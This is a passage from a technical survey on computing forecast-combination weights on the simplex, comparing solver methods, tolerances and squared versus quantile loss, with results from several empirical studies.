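In the third step, the equations for all three forecasters give weights of 1.5, 1.5 and −2, which lie outside the simplex. The method therefore moves towards them only until a weight reaches zero, then drops that forecaster. It stops at the last row, which meets the optimality conditions, as the earlier calculation for C showed. The method always stops eventually, because each step lowers the loss, so no set of active forecasters can recur, and there are finitely many sets.

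### Following a path of solutions

Path methods solve a family of problems by tracking how the solution changes as one parameter changes. The best-known example is least-angle regression, which Efron and colleagues published in 2004. Its lasso version starts with a large penalty λ and all coefficients at zero, then lowers λ. Variables enter one by one as their correlation with the remaining error reaches that of the variables already in use.

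The coefficients move along straight lines until an event ends the segment, so one linear system gives the whole segment. For problems with constraints, Schmelzer and Hastie list four such events: a coefficient reaches a bound, a coefficient leaves one, an inequality starts to bind, or a binding inequality stops binding. The method computes when each would happen, goes to the earliest, updates its lists of coefficients at bounds and binding inequalities, and solves again.

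Changing λ has no effect on the solution on the simplex, because the penalty is constant there. If the analyst allows negative weights that still sum to one, the solution does change with λ. Gaines and Zhou start the path from the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, but every point on the simplex ties for that minimum. They break the tie by solving a QP at the largest relevant λ. For forecast weights, that QP gives the simplex weights, so the path method has to solve the original problem before it can begin.

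Zhou and Lange (2013), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, work in the opposite direction, starting from the unconstrained solution and adding a penalty of ρ for each unit by which a constraint is violated. A finite ρ is enough to remove the violation. Consider the three forecasters from earlier, with variances 1, 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.5 between the first and third. If the weights always sum to one and ρ applies only to negative weights, the path starts at 0.667, 0.467 and −0.133. The weights are 0.583, 0.483 and −0.067 at ρ = 0.25, and they reach the QP solution of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at ρ = 0.5.

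Hobson, Butcher and Lentati (2026), in *CLASSO*, fix a fault in Gaines and Zhou's method that appears when coefficients must be non-negative. The method finds the direction of the next segment by solving a linear system that treats every binding constraint as an equation. The bound on a coefficient at zero involves none of the non-zero coefficients, so its row in the system is all zeros and the matrix has no inverse. In three tests with sign constraints on a standard data set of 442 diabetes patients and ten variables, Hobson and colleagues found the matrix singular at every point they checked.

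When the inverse does not exist, the published software uses a pseudo-inverse, but this does not correct the underlying mistake. The older method still treats the bound on a coefficient that is due to leave zero as an equation, which holds the coefficient at zero. Hobson and colleagues found that the computed direction was then wrong by 69 to 100 per cent, though they tested only this calculation and not the complete algorithm. CLASSO instead solves a small QP at each corner of the path, with the bounds as inequalities, to determine which coefficients move.

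They also found that the method may never finish, even when its direction is correct. The dual values at a corner may not be unique, and recomputing them from scratch at each step can produce an endless series of ever shorter steps along the same straight segment. In one example, λ shrinks by a factor of seven at each step and never reaches zero. CLASSO follows the smallest valid dual values throughout, and a computer-checked proof shows that this always reaches the end of the path.

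The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a strictly convex loss. When there are more coefficients than observations, as is common in forecasting panels, CLASSO adds a small ridge term, so it solves a slightly different problem. In six such tests, its default setting raised the original objective by up to 4 per cent at some values of λ.

Tracing a solution path is worthwhile when the analyst wants many solutions, for example to choose a budget by cross-validation. On the diabetes data, CLASSO traced six paths in 0.14 seconds, while solving separate QPs at 1,000 values of λ took 0.99 seconds. Solving one QP is simpler when the analyst needs only a single set of simplex weights.

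### From vertex to vertex

George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programmes, which shares only its name with the unit simplex, uses the fact that some solution lies at a vertex. It starts at any vertex, moves along an edge that lowers the objective to the next vertex, and repeats until no edge from the current vertex lowers the objective.

For A and B at τ = 0.9, the method starts with all the weight on B. It raises the weight on A, w, from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, and the loss falls from 2.6 to 1.4 and then to 1.2. The dual values determine each move. At w = 0.2, where the combination fits period 1 exactly, the earlier calculation gave a_1 = 1.1. This is 0.2 above the upper limit, so each unit of positive error added in period 1 lowers the loss by 0.2. The error in period 1 can rise by one unit before the error in period 2 reaches zero, at w = 0.4. All the dual values are then within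 their limits, so the method stops.

Under quantile loss, an edge of the feasible set often continues in the same direction past several vertices, which allows a shortcut. A 1973 algorithm by Barrodale and Roberts for absolute errors goes straight to the point with the lowest loss along that line, using a weighted median calculation like the one for two forecasters. Koenker and D'Orey adapted the algorithm to other quantile levels.

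The simplex method is fast in practice, but Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that it can visit exponentially many vertices on contrived problems.

### Through the interior

Interior-point methods, which have a polynomial-time guarantee, stay away from the boundary until the end. They add a barrier to the objective, −μ times the sum of the logarithms of the variables that must be non-negative, which becomes infinite as any of them approaches zero. For each μ the combined objective has a single minimum inside the feasible set, and as μ falls this minimum traces a curve, the central path, towards the solution. The method lowers μ in stages and solves one linear system at each stage.

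The number of interior-point iterations depends little on the size of the problem. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026), which tests new interior-point software for portfolio problems, reports nine iterations for three of the six solvers it compares on a QP with 2,597 variables. The six solvers took between 17 and 58 milliseconds.

### Gradient steps and softmax weights

First-order methods avoid solving linear systems. The simplest takes a small step against the slope of the loss, then projects the weights onto the simplex by replacing them with the nearest permitted weights. The projection subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the remaining weights sum to one.

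If the weights on A, B and C start equal and each step is 0.01 times the gradient of the squared loss, the weight on C falls from 0.333 to 0.302 in the first step. It is 0.013 after eleven steps and exactly zero after twelve, when the weights on A and B are 0.5 each.

The slope of quantile loss does not shrink near the minimum, so with a fixed step the weights jump back and forth across the kink. The steps therefore have to get smaller, which is slow. A better method is primal-dual hybrid gradient, which updates the weights and the dual values a_t together. It moves the weights against the sums Σ_t a_t e_it and projects them onto the simplex, then moves each a_t in the direction of that period's combined error and clips it to the range from τ − 1 to τ. An extrapolation in the second step makes the method converge. Its only heavy computations are multiplications by the error table, which suit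 a graphics processor (GPU). PDLP, a general LP solver, adds restarts and other refinements to it, and *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) calls it a potential "new horse in the race".

Fakoor and colleagues avoid both the LP and the projection. They write the weights as a softmax of free parameters φ_1 to φ_K,

w_i = e^(φ_i) / Σ_l e^(φ_l),

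which makes them positive and makes them sum to one whatever the parameters are. They then apply stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of the data at each step. They concede that the LP is "conceptually tidy" but find it too heavy at scale, while small batches and GPUs cope with very large data sets. They add that the randomness of the method, along with stopping early, limits overfitting. The same code also extends to weights that vary with the circumstances of each forecast, which a neural network can supply and a fixed LP cannot.

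If the parameters start out equal, so do the weights, and stopping early leaves the weights somewhere between equal weights and the best fit. This resembles the shrinkage towards equal weights discussed earlier, with the number of steps in place of λ.

One drawback of the softmax method is that its weights are never exactly zero. With the same step size of 0.01, plain gradient descent from equal weights leaves C with a weight of 0.017 after 1,000 steps and 0.00017 after 100,000, whereas the projection method reached zero in twelve steps.

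The other is that the loss is no longer convex in the parameters. With A and B alone, the squared loss varies between 5 and 30 as a function of φ_1 − φ_2, and a bounded convex function on a line must be constant. For squared loss this creates no false minima, because at finite parameters the slope is zero only when all the (Gw)_i are equal, and such weights are optimal. But it does create plateaus. With a weight of 0.001 on A, the slope of the loss in φ_1 is a thousandth of its slope in the weight itself, so a weight that has wrongly become tiny recovers very slowly.

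Fakoor and colleagues' reasons are strongest when there are millions of observations or when the weights vary. With 20 forecasters and 200 periods, the LP is easy to solve.

### How fast current solvers are

Recent benchmarks support that judgement, though none uses forecast weights. *D-PDLP* (2026), which spreads PDLP over several GPUs, describes the simplex and interior-point methods as highly effective for small and medium LPs and presents first-order methods as the alternative for very large ones. *cuPDLPx* (2025) is an open first-order GPU solver.

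Most authors test QP solvers on the Maros–Mészáros collection of convex problems. *cuPDQPx* (2026), which introduces a first-order GPU solver, reports that the commercial solver Gurobi was the fastest overall on this collection at both accuracies tested. On the 60 smallest problems, Gurobi averaged 0.004 seconds, while a GPU version of the open first-order solver SCS took 0.27 seconds at the looser accuracy. Most problems in the collection, like a QP with 20 forecasters, are small enough that their linear systems take little time to solve.

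The gap has narrowed on harder problems. In *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026), the new first-order solver OSQP-LF matched Gurobi's 0.77 seconds on the same collection, but interior-point methods were faster when the required accuracy was 10⁻⁸. On lasso and robust-regression problems built from large sparse tables, OSQP-LF was the fastest solver at both accuracies, and 6.5 times as fast as Gurobi at the higher one.

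Most of these timings come from people testing their own software, and they are less reliable than the counts of solved problems. Two papers ran the same three earlier GPU solvers on the 134 problems, to an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ and with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Solver | Solved in both tests | Average time, June 2026 | Average time, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQP | 118 | 23.9 s | 28.5 s |
| PDHCG | 111 | 112.4 s | 33.5 s |
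| HPR-QP | 124 | 16.1 s | 10.6 s |

The June figures are from *Restarted Reflected Halpern Acceleration for Augmented Primal-Dual Methods* (2026), whose own solver solved 125 problems. The August ones are from *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026), whose solver solved 126. The counts agree exactly, but one solver's time differs by a factor of more than three. (The averages are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few slow problems.)

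No solver in either test solved all 134 problems, whereas in *cuPDQPx* Gurobi solved all of them at the looser accuracy. An analyst with an ordinary panel has little reason to use a GPU.

### When the optimum is flat, the method picks the answer

Most forecasters care less about speed than about which weights the software returns when several sets are equally good. At τ = 0.5, every weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the minimum loss. If A and B next predict 10 and 14, the combined forecast will be between 11.6 and 12.4, depending on the method and its starting point.

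| Method | Weight on A | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex method, starting from B | 0.4 | 12.4 |
| Simplex method, starting from A | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| Interior-point method without a final vertex step | 0.5 | 12 |
| Projected or softmax gradient, starting from equal weights | 0.5 | 12 |

The simplex method stops at the first optimal vertex it reaches. The interior-point method approaches the point in the flat range where the product of the variables that can be positive is largest, which here is the middle by symmetry. Many LP packages then run a crossover that moves the answer to a vertex, so the same software can return 0.5 or an end of the range depending on one setting. Gradient methods stop wherever they first reach the flat range, so a run that starts at equal weights, which are already in the range, stays there.

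The tie with D, the forecaster who matched the average of A and B, works the same way under squared loss. Suppose A, B and D next predict 10, 14 and 15. An active-set method that starts from D stops immediately and forecasts 15. If it starts from A, it adds B but not D and forecasts 12. An interior-point method gives each forecaster a weight of one third and forecasts 13.

An analyst who changes software, or just the order of the columns, may get a different forecast from the same data, even though none of these programs is in error. A small ridge term removes this dependence on software and column order if the solver is accurate enough for the term to affect the solution.

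### Real zeros and small numbers

Active-set methods, the simplex method and projection set weights to exactly zero. Interior-point methods return small positive numbers instead, and the analyst has to judge which to treat as zero.

A cutoff on the weight alone can misclassify a forecaster whose best weight is zero. Suppose an interior-point method stops at μ = 10⁻⁸. With A, B and C under squared loss, C's weight is then about μ/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. With two forecasters whose errors have variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1, the second forecast is the first plus noise. The second forecaster's best weight is also exactly zero, but the loss is almost flat nearby, so the method returns about 4 × 10⁻⁵, some 16,000 times C's weight. A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ would count this forecaster as active.

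Checking the excess as well is safer. The excess is the amount by which an excluded forecaster's (Gw)_i is above the active forecasters' common value. C's excess is 7 − 5 = 2, which confirms its zero weight. The other forecaster's excess is 0, so it lies exactly on the border between inclusion and exclusion, and no tolerance can determine whether it is active. After choosing the active forecasters, the analyst can solve the linear equations for them alone, which removes most of the remaining error. If any of the resulting weights is negative, the choice of active forecasters was wrong.

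Throughout, Hobson and colleagues solve their small QPs only to an accuracy of 10⁻⁵, use the result to decide which coefficients move, and then recompute the numbers from linear equations. Without the recomputation, the predicted positions of the corners were off by about one part in 10,000, enough to make the list of active coefficients inconsistent at the next corner. Tightening a cutoff can also make the result worse. When the cutoff for classifying a borderline coefficient was tighter than the accuracy of the computation, the method excluded the coefficient and followed a different path.

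### What a tolerance guarantees

A solver stops when violations of the constraints and optimality conditions fall below a tolerance, typically 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ relative to the size of the problem. This limits the error in the loss more tightly than the error in the weights. For A and B under squared loss, weights whose loss is within 0.01 per cent of the minimum can differ from the best weights by 0.0022. Under quantile loss at τ = 0.9, weights with the same precision in the loss are within 0.00012 of the best ones, because quantile loss rises in a straight line from a kink at its minimum, while squared loss curves gently upwards.

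When forecasts are near-copies, the solver's tolerance can change the next forecast substantially. If D's forecast for period 1 had been 8.5001 instead of 8.5, the best squared loss would be about 4.9997, with nearly all the weight on D. Half A and half B has a loss of 5, only 0.006 per cent higher. A solver with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ could stop at either, and the next forecast would be 15 or 12.

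The analyst can check an approximate answer without relying on the solver's report. For the LP, any dual values between τ − 1 and τ give a lower limit on the loss, as the derivation of the dual showed. Suppose a solver stops early at τ = 0.9 and returns a weight of 0.41 on A with dual values 0.9, 0.69, −0.1 and −0.1. The loss at that weight is 1.24. The dual values give sums of 1.23 for A and 1.18 for B, so no weights can have a loss below 1.18. The loss is therefore within 0.06 of the minimum, which is in fact 1.2. If a solver returns dual values slightly outside their range, clipping them to the range keeps the lower limit valid.

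For the QP the corresponding lower limit needs only the weights. By convexity, no point on the simplex has a squared loss below

2 min_i (Gw)_i − w'Gw.

At the best weights, this lower limit equals the loss. At other weights, it can be well below the minimum loss. For example, with a weight of 0.501 on A, the loss is 5.0001 and the limit is 4.90, although the minimum is 5. A large gap between the loss and the limit may therefore mean only that the solver should run a little longer. A gap near zero proves that the loss is close to its minimum, but other weights may give the same loss.

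## Whether the choice of loss changes the weights and the forecasts

Quantile loss and squared loss can lead to different weights for two reasons. The ideal weights, which an analyst would choose if the distribution of the errors were known, may differ. Or the ideal weights may be the same, and only the estimates from a short record differ.

### When the ideal weights agree

Under squared loss only the means, variances and covariances of the errors affect the ideal weights, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* notes. Other losses respond to the whole shape of the distribution. Elliott and Timmermann (2004), in *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*, identified a large class of cases in which the shape makes no difference. Their result has four premises:

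- The errors are elliptically symmetric, so their contours of equal probability are ellipses. The normal distribution and the fat-tailed multivariate t distribution both qualify.
- The loss depends only on the combined error.
- The combination includes a constant, chosen together with the weights.
- The analyst minimises the expected loss, not the loss in a sample.

The ideal weights are then the same for every such loss, and only the constant differs.

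With elliptical errors, the same weights are ideal for every convex loss. The combined error is m + sZ, where m is its mean, s its standard deviation and Z a variable whose distribution does not depend on the weights. The constant offsets m, so the weights matter only through s. Increasing s around the same mean never lowers the expected value of a convex loss, so the ideal weights are those with the smallest s. The same reasoning applies when the weights must lie on the simplex, with s minimised over the permitted weights.

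### Without a constant

Simplex weights leave out the constant, and this changes what the quantile level does. For any error r,

quantile loss = ½|r| + (τ − ½)r.

Adding this up over the periods gives

training loss at τ = training loss at 0.5 + (τ − ½) Σ_i w_i Σ_t e_it.

The quantile level therefore affects the weights only through each forecaster's total error. A's errors add up to 4 and B's to −6, which is why the best weight on A is 0.6 at τ = 0.1 and 0.4 at τ = 0.9. If both totals were zero, the best weights would be the same at every quantile level, and the combination would give the same number for its 10 per cent and 90 per cent quantiles.

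Suppose two forecasters have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The first is unbiased and the second forecasts 1 too high on average. The ideal weights on the second forecaster are as follows.

| Loss | With a constant | Without a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without a constant, the weights must both reduce the spread of the errors and shift the forecast up or down. At τ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.142 without a constant and 0.124 with one.

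### When the forecasters report quantiles

The bias in that example was a defect, but forecasts of a high quantile should lie above the mean. Suppose two forecasters have independent normal errors with standard deviations 1 and 2, and each correctly reports a 90 per cent quantile 1.28 standard deviations above its mean forecast. Squared loss on the mean forecasts gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.8. Quantile loss on the quantile forecasts gives it 0.88, because the combination has smaller errors than either forecaster and the second forecaster's quantile is much too high for it.

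Applying the wrong weight of 0.8 to the quantile forecasts raises the expected quantile loss by only 2 per cent here. Minimising squared loss on the quantile forecasts themselves is worse, because it puts all the weight on the first forecaster, which raises the quantile loss by 6 per cent.

### Skewed errors

Elliott and Timmermann found that the ideal weights can change a lot when the loss is asymmetric and the errors are skewed. An example with an exact solution shows how large the change can be. Let the first forecaster's error be X − 1, where X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the forecast is usually a little too high and occasionally far too low. Let the second forecaster's error be 1 − Y, where Y is an independent copy of X, so that the forecast is usually a little too low and occasionally far too high.

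Both variances are 1, so squared loss gives each forecaster half the weight. Under quantile loss with a constant, the ideal weight on the first forecaster is exactly 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9 it is 0.1, because the 90 per cent quantile depends on large positive errors, which only the first forecaster makes. The expected loss is then 0.09, while equal weights with their own best constant give 0.13, which is 45 per cent higher.

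On the simplex without a constant, the same two forecasters each get half the weight at every quantile level, because both are unbiased. The loss is 0.25. Leaving out the constant does more harm here than choosing the weights with the wrong loss.

Absolute and squared loss can also have different ideal weights when the errors are not skewed. Suppose one forecaster's error is standard normal and the other's is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Squared loss gives each forecaster half the weight, but absolute loss gives the normal forecaster 0.555. Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, therefore go too far in stating that the two losses have the same ideal weights for almost any error distribution, provided the weights sum to one.

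The simulations do not reveal the problem. Half of them use a multivariate t distribution, which is elliptical, so the older theorem already guarantees agreement. The errors in the introductory example are almost normal, with a skewness of about 0.01. The claim works better as an approximation than as a theorem. In the counterexample, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.555 lowers the mean absolute error by only 0.9 per cent.

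### One extreme outcome

Estimated weights can differ much more between the two losses than ideal weights do, because a single period can dominate a short record. If the fourth outcome in the running data had been −11 instead of 9, the errors in that period would be −19 for A and −24 for B, and the break-even weight would rise from 0.8 to 4.8.

| Fourth outcome | Best weight on A, squared loss | Best weights on A, τ = 0.5 |
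|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| −11 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 29 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Under squared loss the best weight is the mean of the four break-even weights. After the outcome of −11 that mean is 1.5, so the simplex constraint reduces the weight to 1. The range of best weights under median loss does not change. If A and B next predict 10 and 14, squared loss gives a forecast of 10, and the median weights give a forecast between 11.6 and 12.4. An outlier in the other direction would shift the median range, because the break-even weight would move to the other side of it.

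Whether the median weights are better depends on what happened in the fourth period. If −11 was a typing error, minimising squared loss discards B's forecasts because of a mistake in the data. If it was a real crash and others may follow, A's forecast was closer by 5 when errors mattered most, and an analyst who cares about squared error should want to credit A for that.

### How noisy the estimates are

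Quantile loss protects against outliers, but it estimates the weights less precisely than squared loss when the errors are normal. In a long sample with normal errors, weights estimated with a constant at τ = 0.5 have about 1.57 times the variance of least-squares weights. At τ = 0.1 or 0.9 the factor is about 2.9, because few outcomes fall near the quantile. If the errors instead follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, independently of the forecasts, the fat tails reduce the factor at τ = 0.5 to about 0.6.

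Chan and Pauwels also compared the two losses on the ECB survey, using one-year-ahead forecasts from the third quarter of 1999 to the end of 2018. They kept the four forecasters who answered most regularly. The weights had to sum to one but could be negative. They first estimated the weights on the first half of the roughly 68 quarters, then re-estimated them each quarter on all the data available. They scored both sets of weights under both losses on the second half.

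| Forecast errors in the second half | Squared-loss weights | Absolute-loss weights |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, mean squared | 1.404 | 1.023 |
| Growth, mean absolute | 1.013 | 0.842 |
| Inflation, mean squared | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| Inflation, mean absolute | 0.667 | 0.705 |
| Unemployment, mean squared | 0.528 | 0.675 |
| Unemployment, mean absolute | 0.582 | 0.679 |

For each variable, the weights that did best on one score also did best on the other. Absolute loss did best for growth, where the 2008 crisis produced very large errors, and squared loss did best for inflation and unemployment, where the errors were closer to normal. This is expected from the variance factors, and it suggests that the shape of the errors matters more than the score used to evaluate the forecasts. But the evidence is thin, with about 34 test quarters per variable, no significance tests, and no comparison with equal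 weights.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Researchers have repeatedly found that a simple average forecasts better than weights estimated to be optimal, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. The leading explanation, which Smith and Wallis proposed in 2009 and Claeskens and colleagues developed in 2016, is estimation error. Unlike fixed weights, estimated weights vary from sample to sample, and this variation, multiplied by the difference between the forecasts, adds to the forecast error.

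For unbiased forecasters with normal errors, the size of this cost has a simple formula. Let V be the error variance of the ideal combination of K forecasters. If the analyst estimates the weights from T periods, requiring only that they sum to one, the expected squared error in a new period is

V × (1 + (K − 1)/(T − K)).

With 10 forecasters and 40 quarters, the estimated weights raise the squared error 30 per cent above the ideal. Equal weights are better whenever they raise it by less.

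Equal weights often lose little accuracy. Elliott argued in 2011 that the ideal weights may be far from equal and yet improve only slightly on the simple average if the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose that a shock no forecaster can foresee has variance 0.9, and two forecasters add independent errors with variances 0.05 and 0.15. The ideal weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and they give an error variance of 0.9375. Equal weights give 0.95, only 1.3 per cent more. Weights estimated without a sign restriction would need 77 quarters of data, more than 19 years, to do as well as the average.

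Krüger shows that equal weights are optimal if every forecaster has the same expected score and every pair of forecasters disagrees by the same expected amount. This result also covers forecasts of whole distributions. Under these conditions, the average score in the earlier formula for the linear pool's score does not depend on the weights, so the best weights maximise the disagreement term. Because every pair disagrees equally, that term is largest at equal weights.

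Smith and Wallis also assumed that equal weights were ideal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that their analysis does not carry over directly to other losses, and repeats it for distribution forecasts, a second loss and ideal weights other than one half. When the fixed weight equalled the ideal one, a test almost never found the fixed-weight forecast inferior under either loss.

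Most of this literature concerns symmetric losses. Van Eijk, in *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, argues that the usual case for equal weights does not extend to asymmetric losses, and the exponential example above supports this. Equal weights lost 45 per cent there because the forecasters differed in a way that squared loss does not measure.

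### How much of the estimation error the simplex removes

In the example with variances 0.05 and 0.15, 20 quarters of data give the following expected squared errors.

| Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.94 |
| Equal | 0.95 |
| Estimated on the simplex | about 0.96 |
| Estimated, only summing to one | 0.99 |

The simplex removes about half of the cost of estimation, which is not enough to beat the average.

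The simplex constraint can remove more of the error from estimating weights when the panel is larger. Suppose ten forecasters share an unforeseeable shock with variance 0.9, and each adds an independent error with variance 0.1. Equal weights are optimal and give a squared error of 0.91. Weights estimated from 40 quarters without a sign restriction give 1.18. On the simplex, the squared error cannot exceed 1.0, the error variance of a single forecaster, however bad the estimates are. The constraint therefore removes at least two thirds of the squared error added by estimating the weights.

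At other times the constraint removes almost nothing. If two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 1.5, the ideal weight on the first is 0.6, and its estimate from 20 quarters has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The estimate therefore almost never falls outside the range from 0 to 1, where the constraint would bind. The simplex helps most when forecasters are similar, which is also when the plain average is hardest to improve on.

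### Electricity demand

In their load study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) test the constraint while keeping the loss fixed. For eight New England zones and their total, they chose the weights on their thirteen models from 2015 data and tested them on 2016. They did the same for ten Irish households, using records of about a year and a half. One benchmark used the same quantile loss and forecasts but left the weights unrestricted.

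| Average change in quantile loss from equal weights | Nine New England series | Ten Irish households |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted weights | −0.9% | +0.5% |
| Simplex weights | −1.9% | −0.7% |

In New England, trained weights beat the average with or without the constraint, but the constraint doubled the improvement. For the households, trained weights did slightly worse than the average without the constraint and slightly better with it. With thirteen weights and thousands of hours, sampling noise should be small, so unrestricted weights probably do worse partly because the models' relative accuracy changes from year to year.

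Wang, Zhang and colleagues' main result is a gain of 4.4 per cent over the best single model. Most of that gain comes from combining forecasts rather than from the choice of weights, since the plain average also beat the best single model in all nine New England series. They write that their method had the lowest loss for all nine series and for nine of the ten households, but in their tables it did so for only seven series and six households. They did not test weights chosen by squared loss.

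### Regression models and shipping stores

Lu and Su (2015) tested cross-validated quantile weights on simulated data and on quantiles of stock returns and wages. Gu and colleagues (2025) modified two of those simulation designs and used them for both quantile and asymmetric squared loss, running each case 500 times with samples of 50 to 400.

For the median, equal weights did better than the trained simplex weights in the smallest samples but much worse as the sample grew, especially when the predictors explained much of the outcome. This is partly because, in two of the three designs, the smallest model contains only a constant and each later one adds a variable, so some models are plainly worse than others but still get the same weight. A survey panel of professional forecasters rarely includes anyone as poor as the worst of these models.

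Gu and colleagues also predicted the volume of parcels collected at 175 stores of a shipping company, using 15 nested regressions on up to 14 variables. They ordered the variables either by correlation with the outcome or by p-value in a full regression, and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With 100 stores for training, the losses relative to the largest model were as follows.

| Loss | Trained, ordered by correlation | Equal, ordered by correlation | Trained, ordered by p-value | Equal, ordered by p-value |
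|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, τ = 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.05 | 0.302 | 0.376 | 0.201 | 0.238 |
| Squared | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.239 | 0.441 |
| Asymmetric squared, τ = 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.130 |

Across all training sizes, trained weights beat equal weights in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Squaring makes the gains look larger under squared loss. A squared error of 0.283 against 0.437 corresponds to a typical error about 20 per cent smaller, close to the 16 per cent under quantile loss at τ = 0.5. Each set of weights was tested only on the loss used to train it, so the table does not show whether quantile weights would have won on squared error, or the reverse.

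### Oil prices

In *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026) combined two models of the real price of oil. One fits separate dynamics at each quantile level, and the other has a single mean equation and a volatility that changes over time. Each month from January 2008 to February 2025, they chose the weight between 0 and 1 that minimised quantile loss over the previous 75 months, separately for each horizon up to a year. With two models, this is the same as choosing weights on the simplex. The table gives the average loss relative to the volatility model alone, for two predictors.

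| Predictor and quantile level | Equal weights | Re-optimised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, 10% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, 90% | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Financial uncertainty, 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Financial uncertainty, 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Financial uncertainty, 90% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Re-optimising the weights cut the loss by about 8 per cent at the 10 per cent level and raised it by 2 to 4 per cent at the 90 per cent level. The difference fits the estimation-error explanation. With the financial predictor, the best weight on the quantile model at the 10 per cent level, chosen with hindsight, was 1 at seven of the twelve horizons, so equal weights were far from ideal and re-optimising had room to improve on them. At the 90 per cent level the best weight was near one half for horizons beyond four months, and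 re-optimising could add little but noise. A window of 75 months contains only seven or eight outcomes in a 10 per cent tail.

Weights can also be set from each model's own recent quantile loss, ignoring how the errors combine. For these two predictors, such weights gave the same averages as equal weights, to two decimal places.

### Larger collections and epidemics

Fakoor and colleagues (2021) ran the widest comparison, on 34 data sets. Their most flexible method, in which a neural network supplies the weights, scored best overall on the weighted interval score, which is a sum of quantile losses. Its advantage was greatest where the inputs explained most of the variation in the outcome. Where little was predictable, simple methods came close. They suggest this may be why simple quantile averages have won several forecasting competitions. All their aggregation methods aim at the same kind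 of loss, so the comparison tests the flexibility of the weights.

Weights are hard to train for epidemic forecasts, because the data are revised and a model that does well in one wave may fail in the next. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected quantile forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams. In a 2023 paper, Ray, Brooks and colleagues compared trained and untrained ensembles for the Hub and recommended an equally weighted median of all the forecasts as a robust choice. They found that trained weights could help when some teams had a stable record of good performance.

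### What the experiments hold fixed

An experiment that isolates the effect of the loss has to change the loss while holding the constraint and the length of the record fixed. The studies that report numbers for trained weights differ in what they vary.

| Study | Loss used to choose the weights | Permitted weights | Length of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Pauwels, survey data | Squared and absolute, each scored both ways | Summing to one | One expanding window |
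| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Quantile | Simplex and unrestricted | One split |
| Gu and colleagues | Both, each scored by itself | Simplex | Several sizes |
| Bjørnland and colleagues | Quantile | Simplex | One window |

Only Chan and Pauwels isolate the effect of the loss, using four forecasters and weights that are not constrained to the simplex. The electricity study is the only one to isolate the effect of the simplex constraint, but only under quantile loss. Gu and colleagues vary the sample size, but their design cannot be used to rank the losses.

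The missing experiment would choose weights under each loss, with and without the simplex constraint, from records of several lengths. It would then score all of these weights, and equal weights, under both losses. The differences that Chan and Pauwels found, up to 28 per cent in either direction, would probably shrink on the simplex, because both combined forecasts would have to lie within the range of the individual forecasts, which is narrow in a panel of similar forecasters.
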